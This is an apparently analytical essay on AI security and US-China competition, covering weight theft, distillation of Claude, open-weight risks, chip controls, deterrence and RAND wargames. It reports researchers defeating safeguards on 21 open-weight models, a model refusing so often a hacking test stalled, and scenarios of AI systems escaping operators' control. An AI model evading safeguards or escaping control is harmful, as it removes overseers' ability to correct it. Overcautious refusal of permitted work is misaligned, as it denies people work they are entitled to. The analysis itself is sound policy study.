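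The limit on outgoing data at level 4 relies on models being large. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy it, and the security team has that long to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits would work and how much they would hinder legitimate use. They disagreed even more about whether security measures could stop states. Some thought level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

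On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic responded that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

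If the rating is right, both companies can probably stop most criminals but not a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency. This matters more now that OpenAI sells models it rates Critical for hacking, because a foreign agency that stole the weights could run them without OpenAI's monitoring. Better security would slow research, as ProtoThema notes, so a company that tightened its controls alone might fall behind its competitors. That is a fair reason to involve the government, although doing so would also let the companies share the cost.

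A spy who learns the methods behind a model may not need its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to these methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Limits on outgoing data can't stop a method from leaking through a conversation at a conference. The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest levels, a company would also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications, which many of them would presumably resent.

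In the best-documented case of theft, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building AI companies in China, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*. Officials and data center operators also told consultants at Gladstone AI about an attack on a leading American company's AI data center in which attackers stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*. That account is secondhand and doesn't identify what they took.

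### Copying through distillation

A company can distill a rival's model without access to the weights. It sends the rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

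In some requests, the companies asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which gives another model an example of how to work through a problem. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so its own model could learn from the scores. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who run networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

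Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which ordinary customers rarely do.

The US government has since made the same accusation. In April a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*. In September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies described millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew, according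 to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They also disputed DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress", and that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to its own science. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to contain its AI industry. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that American developers arguably trained on pirated books and scraped articles themselves. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American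 company, used outputs from a Moonshot model in training its own.

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies copied American models, but weaker evidence that they depend on copying. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. Traffic records can't establish this, because they show what a company collected, not how much its model improved. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without the American data, which only the Chinese companies could easily do.

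Stopping distillation is difficult. Developers can check customers' identities and look for accounts that run around the clock. The agencies also suggest sending suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them, but a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why. Tom's Hardware reports that some buyers avoid the developers' checks altogether by purchasing records of other people's conversations with the models.

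Staged access slows distillation as well as misuse, because copying a model this way requires querying it. A Chinese company would struggle to collect millions of answers from a model that only a few dozen selected organizations may use.

### Releasing the weights

Open-weight models have benefits for users and researchers. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recognized this advantage but also noted that the developer can no longer see how people use the model. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, businesses can adapt it, and no supplier can switch it off. After the dispute over Claude, a defense ministry might value that protection from being cut off more than most customers do.

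In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because its spies are good at stealing and most technology companies are badly protected. He thought keeping models closed would mainly deny them to small companies, universities and friendly countries. The reported level 3 ratings give this argument some support. But a release makes the weights available to every criminal gang too, whereas a single government that stole them would have good reason to guard them.

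A company also can't undo an open release, though it can open a closed model later, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it.

Open-weight models' safeguards don't offer much protection. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that SaferAI, another nonprofit, gave it. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, according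 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so a sensible test would measure what it can do after it has been altered. RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed evaluation practices suited to open release and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the first four practices, and most met none. The other 36 aren't necessarily dangerous, but their developers released them without the checks RAND thinks necessary to find out. The US government may not find out either, because its voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

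A model without safeguards is only as harmful as its abilities allow. The novices in the Active Site biology trial used models with the safety filters off and still mostly failed. Hacking is different because the agent can do the work itself. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Website owners worried about the same problem during the PHP emergency, and here an attacker could have used a model that no company can withdraw.

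*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for release options between fully open and fully closed. For example, a developer might first give the weights to vetted researchers and publish them only if the researchers found nothing alarming. This would keep many of the research benefits, but the developer would have to wait while its competitors released freely.

### How large is the gap?

In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had advanced so far that restricting models like Claude Mythos no longer made sense. Whether he is right depends on how far open-weight models are behind the frontier.

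Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated the gap from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability, and has also measured hacking separately. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A comparison by country appears in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks. Their results range from about three months to seven:

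| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model and best public closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
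| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and best American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Raschka's leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models.

A lag of a few months matters more when models improve quickly. METR, which tests models mostly on software tasks, reported in November 2026 that the length of task they can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, a model 6.5 months behind can complete tasks only 1/3.5 as long, since 2^(6.5/3.6) ≈ 3.5. The best public models managed tasks of up to 27 hours, so the trailing model would manage about eight. With Raschka's three-month lag, the factor is about 1.8, and the trailing model would manage about 15 hours.

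These figures mix different tests, so they are only a rough guide, but they show why a shrinking lag in months can mislead. AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking fell from between 6 and 10 months in 2025 to between 4 and 7 in 2026, while its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from eight months to 4.7. At the midpoint of each range, closed models could handle tasks 2^(8/8) = 2 times as long as open models could by the earlier estimates, and 2^(5.5/4.7) ≈ 2.3 times as long by the later ones. On this reckoning, the open models did not get any closer in ability even though their lag in months shrank.

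The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which inflates their models' scores. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate the lag.

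All these estimates also compare released models. According to The Cipher Brief, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in July that GLM-5.2 was as good as the "currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI found the same model months behind on hacking. The two assessments may differ partly because the strongest American models were restricted for much of that summer, so Sacks may not have counted them as "available". The leading companies' unreleased models are further ahead still.

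Uren is right that restrictions on a closed model can't keep its abilities from spreading for long. But calling the restrictions "moot" is too strong if they delay that spread by even four months, because a software maker can fix many flaws in that time.

### Why the gap isn't larger

Chinese AI models are about six months behind American ones, a shorter lag than one would expect from the difference in computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, making up that difference would take four halvings, or 32 months.

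Followers can catch up partly because America's computing power is divided among several rival companies, which use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers are also skilled. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips, and more than half the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. Researchers everywhere also read the same published papers, which saves followers from repeating the leaders' mistakes.

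The rest presumably comes from distillation, stolen methods and American chips, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The proportions matter for policy. If Chinese developers are catching up mainly through distillation, they will stay behind the models they copy, and better account checks would widen the gap. If they are catching up mainly through their own research, the checks would change little and China might one day take the lead.

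How long the gap lasts may also depend on money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and giving models away is a poor way to close that difference. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the long-term question is more about economics than ability. It suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their many users, while open models win customers for repetitive work that doesn't need the best model.

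### Restricting chips or selling them

Anthropic favors strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that Chinese companies need the chips both to develop models independently and to distill Claude on a large scale, so the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for controls. The argument is weaker for distillation than for independent development. Anthropic itself says distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost, and Anthropic supplies the computing that generates Claude's answers. A shortage of chips therefore gives a country more reason to distill.

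Chip controls would still limit what China could do with a copied or stolen model. A very good hacking agent is less useful to an army that can run only a hundred copies than to one that can run a million.

Sacks and Nvidia, the leading chip designer, take the opposing view that America should sell its technology widely. They have argued that if American companies stay out of a market, Huawei will take it and other countries will build their AI on Chinese chips. Sales also pay for American research, and a customer who depends on American chips is easier to influence. This is a good argument for selling to India or Brazil, but a weaker one for selling to China, whose government has said plainly that it wants to make its own chips and is unlikely to stop trying just because it can buy some in the meantime. Both sides also have money at stake, since controls hold back Anthropic's competitors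 and sales enrich Nvidia.

US policy has drawn on both sides. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The permission did not cover Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips. Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours still described China's AI companies as severely short of chips.

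The government has also threatened to punish copying directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, according to CNN. Such penalties could hurt a company like Alibaba, which does business around the world, but they would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

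On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and would provide simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

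These rules could slow the spread of frontier capabilities more than anything Washington does, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The simpler licensing suggests that Beijing does not intend to stop open releases, which have won Chinese developers users worldwide. But the rules would give Beijing the power to hold back a particular model, for instance one as good at hacking as Mythos.

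### Using the delay

Helen Toner of CSET assumes that capabilities will spread whatever governments do. In her essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that the first model with a new ability is expensive to build, but that the cost then falls until many people can afford one. Preventing the spread permanently would require increasingly tight control over ordinary computers. She proposes that society use the period before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it.

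Her approach works the same way for all four routes. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer whether the attacker's model was stolen, copied or downloaded. But the approach still depends on other measures. Defenders need staged access to a new model, and they need the developer to test it honestly so that they know early what it can do. Better weight security and chip controls could lengthen the buffer, though neither can make it permanent.

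Some defenses take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Browser makers can fix hundreds of flaws in a few months, but the White House's new rules on screening DNA orders take full effect 11 months after their announcement. By the estimates above, an open-weight model could match today's best public models well before that. Replacing a widely used encryption method would take longer still. Governments would have to start on defenses like these before any model has the dangerous ability, based on a forecast.

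## Would leading in AI give one country decisive power?

American AI models lead Chinese ones by about six months. Many officials and executives in Washington believe that a lead in AI could decide which country dominates the world. Several RAND researchers doubt this and think the belief itself is dangerous because it could push governments into a war.

### The winner-takes-all argument

The argument that leading in AI would give one country decisive power begins with AI systems learning to do AI research. The country with the best models could then improve them faster than its rivals improve theirs, so its lead would keep growing. Eventually it could build a weapon that disarms its rivals, or an economy that dwarfs theirs, and nobody could catch up.

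The White House has adopted the language of this argument, though not every step of it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, Lawfare reports. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the American lead was so short that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate that AGI might bring "a significant first-mover advantage", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Such an advantage goes to whoever arrives first and is hard for latecomers to get.

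AI companies have also promoted the idea of a race. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that this idea helps companies that want government contracts and lighter regulation, though some of its promoters sincerely believe it. The companies' motives are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't make it false.

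In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies use advanced AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that support it. More recently, he has also argued that a lead would let democracies slow down and make AI safer. If they slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them, so democracies should keep the lead "as large as possible".

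For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Tests repeatedly show Chinese models behind, but Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian concludes that the difficulty is mostly psychological. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, because a country that never feels far enough ahead will never use the time its lead gives it.

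### Does a lead keep growing?

On METR's figures, American models can now handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as Chinese models can. If automated AI research halved METR's doubling time for task length to 1.8 months in both countries, a 6.5-month lead would mean handling tasks about 12 times as long (2^(6.5/1.8) ≈ 12).

The leader would then be much stronger at any moment, but the follower would still reach each level 6.5 months later. For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader needs something the follower can't copy, or it has to hold the follower back. Computing power is the best candidate. If AI systems do the research, a country's supply of chips determines how many AI researchers it can run, and the United States has far more chips. Distillation, stolen methods and published papers help the follower.

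The second step of the argument is therefore possible but far from certain. If it fails, the leader's superiority is temporary, and its importance depends on how much the leader can do in that time. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months is almost meaningless for war, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. It also quotes Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, who warns that China has unreleased models, so the real gap may differ from the public one.

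### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or a perfect defense against them. The task is extremely complex, and the attacker can't test its plan on the real target. The defender can also use decoys, move its forces at random, keep its systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads.

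As a rough calculation of how hard it is to destroy every launcher, suppose the defender has 200 and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 200 with a probability of 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one. But if the launchers share a weakness, such as a communications system that a hacker could shut down, one attack could disable many at once. The defender therefore benefits from having several kinds of weapon that depend on different systems.

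If Fearon is right, even a country with a vastly bigger economy can't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

Under his argument, a country with superior AI might still win a conventional war at sea or take over most of the world's software industry. But even the crippling cyberattack that Mitre imagined would leave a nuclear-armed victim with its missiles, so the attacker could not safely demand surrender.

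### Turning a lead into power

The economic version of the argument has a different weakness. A better model does not make a country richer or stronger until people use it. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to increase national power through thousands of separate uses in business, government, schools and the armed forces. They warn that this may take longer than some enthusiasts claim.

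Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), also posted by RAND, applies this point to security. It argues that private companies and universities will make most AI-driven discoveries, and that these will soon reach America's rivals. The government therefore has a short time to turn each discovery into something useful, such as a stronger defense or a new weapon. The article recommends a "conversion machine", meaning offices that can anticipate breakthroughs, judge which ones matter, and develop and deploy new capabilities before rivals do. Most of the relevant advances are now in cybersecurity, but the article says biology, codebreaking, electronic warfare and materials could follow.

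The Pentagon's procedures show why speed matters. New models used to wait 18 months or more for access to classified networks. If rivals match a new model after six months, they would have caught up before any American officer had used it there. The new wait, under three months, leaves some time to train people and change plans. CSET considers a related process, "authorization to operate", a major barrier to getting secure systems to troops quickly.

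A country with weaker models can also benefit from putting them to military use quickly. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to command systems. By that reasoning, a country three months behind in models but a year ahead in using them would have the stronger army.

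A CSET report on "theories of victory" starts from the premise that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. A country or company needs a theory of victory, which explains how building and using AI gives it an advantage over competitors and how that advantage produces a worthwhile result, such as profit or military victory. The report weighs the kinds of advantage that winning might bring and describes six theories for turning them into such results.

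Each part of such a theory can fail separately. A company with the best model makes a profit only if customers will pay extra for it, and a free model from three months ago may be good enough for most of them. In the Iran war, Maven helped the United States strike targets quickly, but nobody had shown how quick strikes would make Iran stop fighting.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, similarly count at least five races between the United States and China. The two countries are competing to invent the best AI, to bring it into their security agencies, to spread it through their economies without too much disruption, and to supply the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom. A country could invent the best AI and still lose most of the other races.

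### RAND's alternatives to an all-out race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning, but does not propose slowing AI down. It proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that an attack would achieve less, and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals field them.

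In a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller compares the AI race to shooting the rapids, where much of the task is staying afloat. Governments have little control over the technology's pace and direction and can't see far ahead. Frelinger adds that nobody has mapped this river, so a route that looked safe may lead to a boulder.

The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons on the ground, which gave each a reason to fire first in a crisis. By the late 1960s their arsenals could survive an attack, so a leader who received an alarming report had time to check it. Frelinger and Mueller want leaders to have the same kind of time in a crisis over AI.

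This advice is sensible if the transition is long. The nuclear transition took more than ten years, but a country that expects AGI within two may not have time to make its data centers and power supply resilient. Frelinger thinks the period could last much longer than some people imagine, because AI will advance unevenly across fields. Someone who accepts the winner-takes-all argument would also object that surviving the transition is little comfort to the country that comes second. To answer that objection, Frelinger and Mueller would need Fearon's argument, or one like it, to be right.

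The conversion article and the Rideout strategy agree on defensive uses, even though the first urges the government to hurry and the second tries to reduce the need for haste. A government that quickly uses a new hacking model to repair its own networks converts its lead and also becomes harder to surprise.

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that nobody can know how AI will develop, and that officials should prepare to change their plans when events force them to. They note that the attacks of September 11 and the invasion of Ukraine upended the priorities of presidents who could have seen the underlying trends but had not planned for the worst outcomes.

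RAND has described eight futures that differ in who ends up with AGI, according to geopolitic.ro (2025). In "The New '90s", a few centralized projects develop AGI and the United States pulls ahead. In "Cold War 2", development is spread more widely and America's rivals, especially China, gain from it. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI. If all of these are possible, a strategy that works only in the first is risky.

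RAND's contributors disagree about whether a faster AI race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's case depends on openness, but a fierce race gives both sides strong reasons to hide what they have. Brundage's argument therefore seems stronger, at least until the two governments find some way to tell each other what they have.

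### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes seriously the prospect of one country dominating through AI, and proposes to prevent it with threats of sabotage. Wang is the executive who had bought the newspaper advertisement two months earlier. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centers. Each state would expect this response, so none would make the bid.

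The proposal has the major advantage of requiring no treaty or trust. Large data centers are also hard to hide and impossible to move. But such a threat works only if states can recognize the behavior they mean to punish. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous online review of the Rideout paper, Frelinger and Mueller criticize MAIM for assuming that a state can tell when its rival is nearing AGI.

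This is a strong objection. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a training run that will produce AGI looks from outside much like one that will produce a slightly better chatbot. Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to judge whether its own models have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A foreign spy agency would know less and might attack too early or miss the moment.

MAIM and Rideout also draw different lessons from the Cold War, and a government can't fully pursue both strategies. MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage, since otherwise the threat of sabotage isn't credible. Frelinger and Mueller want to make them hard to sabotage, because the nuclear standoff became more stable when each side's weapons could survive an attack.

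In the same collection as Fearon, Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack on AI projects into three groups. A country can protect its facilities so that attacks fail, threaten to retaliate, or give its rivals reasons to accept the status quo, for example by sharing technology. Threats of retaliation are hardest to make credible against hacking or assassination, because the victim may never prove who was responsible. This makes MAIM less stable, since a state that expects to get away with sabotage has less reason to save it for an emergency.

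### How a false belief can lead to an attack

A study described in a RAND newsletter found that the AGI race could work like a prisoner's dilemma, with each country rushing because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who can't communicate each have a reason to betray the other, although both would do better if both stayed silent.

The same reasoning applies to attacks on AI projects. In the table below, countries A and B each decide whether to attack the other's project. The numbers are invented. Dominating the world is worth 10, being dominated is worth 0, and ordinary rivalry is worth 8 to each country. If one country attacks, each loses 3, and if both attack, each loses 4. Where the winner takes all, a country that attacks alone is sure to win, and otherwise each has an even chance. A's result comes first.

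| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | If the winner takes all: 5, 5. If not: 8, 8 | If the winner takes all: −3, 7. If not: 5, 5 |
| **A attacks** | If the winner takes all: 7, −3. If not: 5, 5 | If the winner takes all: 1, 1. If not: 4, 4 |

If A is certain that the winner takes all, it does better by attacking whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B waits, and 1 instead of −3 if B attacks. B reasons the same way, so both attack. If the belief is false, each gets 4 when it could have had 8, even though both reasoned correctly from what they believed.

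A does not even have to be certain. Let q be the probability that A gives to the winner taking all. Attacking then looks better in these cases:

- If A expects B to wait: 5 + 2q > 8 − 3q, so q must be above 0.6
- If A expects B to attack: 4 − 3q > 5 − 8q, so q must be above 0.2

Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not the belief is true. For example, a government that gives the winner-takes-all story only a 30 percent chance of being right might still attack because it expects its rival to attack.

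The result also depends on how much the attacker would lose by attacking. If it would lose more than 5, perhaps because the victim would respond with nuclear weapons, even a firm believer would wait as long as it expected B to wait. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country might well lead to a loss that large. The attacker would lose much less from sabotage that nobody can trace, so such a conflict is more likely to start that way.

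### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND's Societal Warfare games, which deal with foreign influence, belong to a larger series meant to show how officials might reason in a crisis over AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the games work. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet members that advises the president in an emergency. Some players have held such jobs, and others are civil servants, military officers or researchers. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

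The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics much as they are today. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what it means, consider options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. Notetakers record which questions divided the players and which abilities and plans they wished they had. By October 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

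The Cyber Surprise scenario, which RAND ran six times in 2025, comes closest to the situation in the table. In the scenario, described in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can write, analyze and repair software. The United States starts losing its secret access to Chinese networks because LING MAO is fixing the flaws that American spies relied on. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China, but the attacker could be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or somebody taking advantage of the confusion.

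Many players wanted to escalate by sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in power, which they thought could justify the risk of retaliation. But they admitted that they knew little about what LING MAO could do, or even how advanced comparable American models were.

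In this story, China first repairs its own computers. The United States sees this defensive measure as a threat because it takes away an advantage the country was used to having. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it could easily happen in reality, since both countries can now use AI to repair their software. It also complicates the Rideout strategy, because a rival may see growing American resilience as a threat.

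As in the Societal Warfare games, RAND wrote the crisis into the scenario, so the results are only modest evidence about what a real government would do. But experienced players favored preventive action while knowing very little about the system they wanted to attack. They did not know enough to sabotage the right project at the right time, although MAIM assumes that governments would.

In the Robot Insurgency games, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players who suspected that China was responsible wanted to prepare for a fight over Taiwan, while those who suspected an AI system acting alone wanted China's help to shut down networks quickly. A government can hardly do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first few days might lead to a war over an accident.

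### Talks between the United States and China

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) examines where the two governments' interests overlap on each of Mitre and Predd's five problems. Both have reasons to cooperate on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from nonexperts and on controlling AI systems that act on their own. On shifts in power and on instability, they have reasons both to compete and to cooperate. Wonder weapons are the only problem that also gives them a reason to fight, because a country without such a weapon might feel it had to strike before its rival finished building one.

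The paper recommends starting with channels that already exist. In November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats could build on this by discussing how to keep AI-enabled systems from accidentally causing escalation. According to the paper, agreements on restraint in advanced military AI would be extremely difficult to reach.

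Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why ordinary arms control would be hard to apply to AI. Inspectors can count missile silos, but military and civilian AI are often the same software, so inspecting either would expose the other side's military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognizable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to government customers. The idea is clever, but the Pentagon now buys much the same models as everyone else, which makes military and civilian AI harder to tell apart.

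Presidents Trump and Xi met several times in 2026. AI and chips were central to their May summit in Beijing, according to The Cipher Brief. After a meeting in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

The US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.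 But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every shot or only that an officer turned the system on.

The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a quick and believable message from Beijing that it had lost control of a system, or was under attack, could have helped the players choose between preparing for war and asking for help. None of the announced commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other's projects. Leaders who think the winner will take everything therefore still have to judge from intelligence reports how close their rival is.

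## Could an AI system itself become a security threat?

A gang can use an AI agent to rob a hospital, but an AI system might also cause harm that nobody wants, by pursuing its task in a way its developer did not intend. In his testimony, Mitre lists this separately as the problem of artificial entities. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

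Most security policy assumes an enemy who makes choices. A government deters a hostile state by threatening something its leaders value, such as their army or economy, but an agent trying to finish a task has nothing comparable to lose. Officials can threaten its developer with penalties, which may make the company more careful but won't stop an agent that has already escaped its control.

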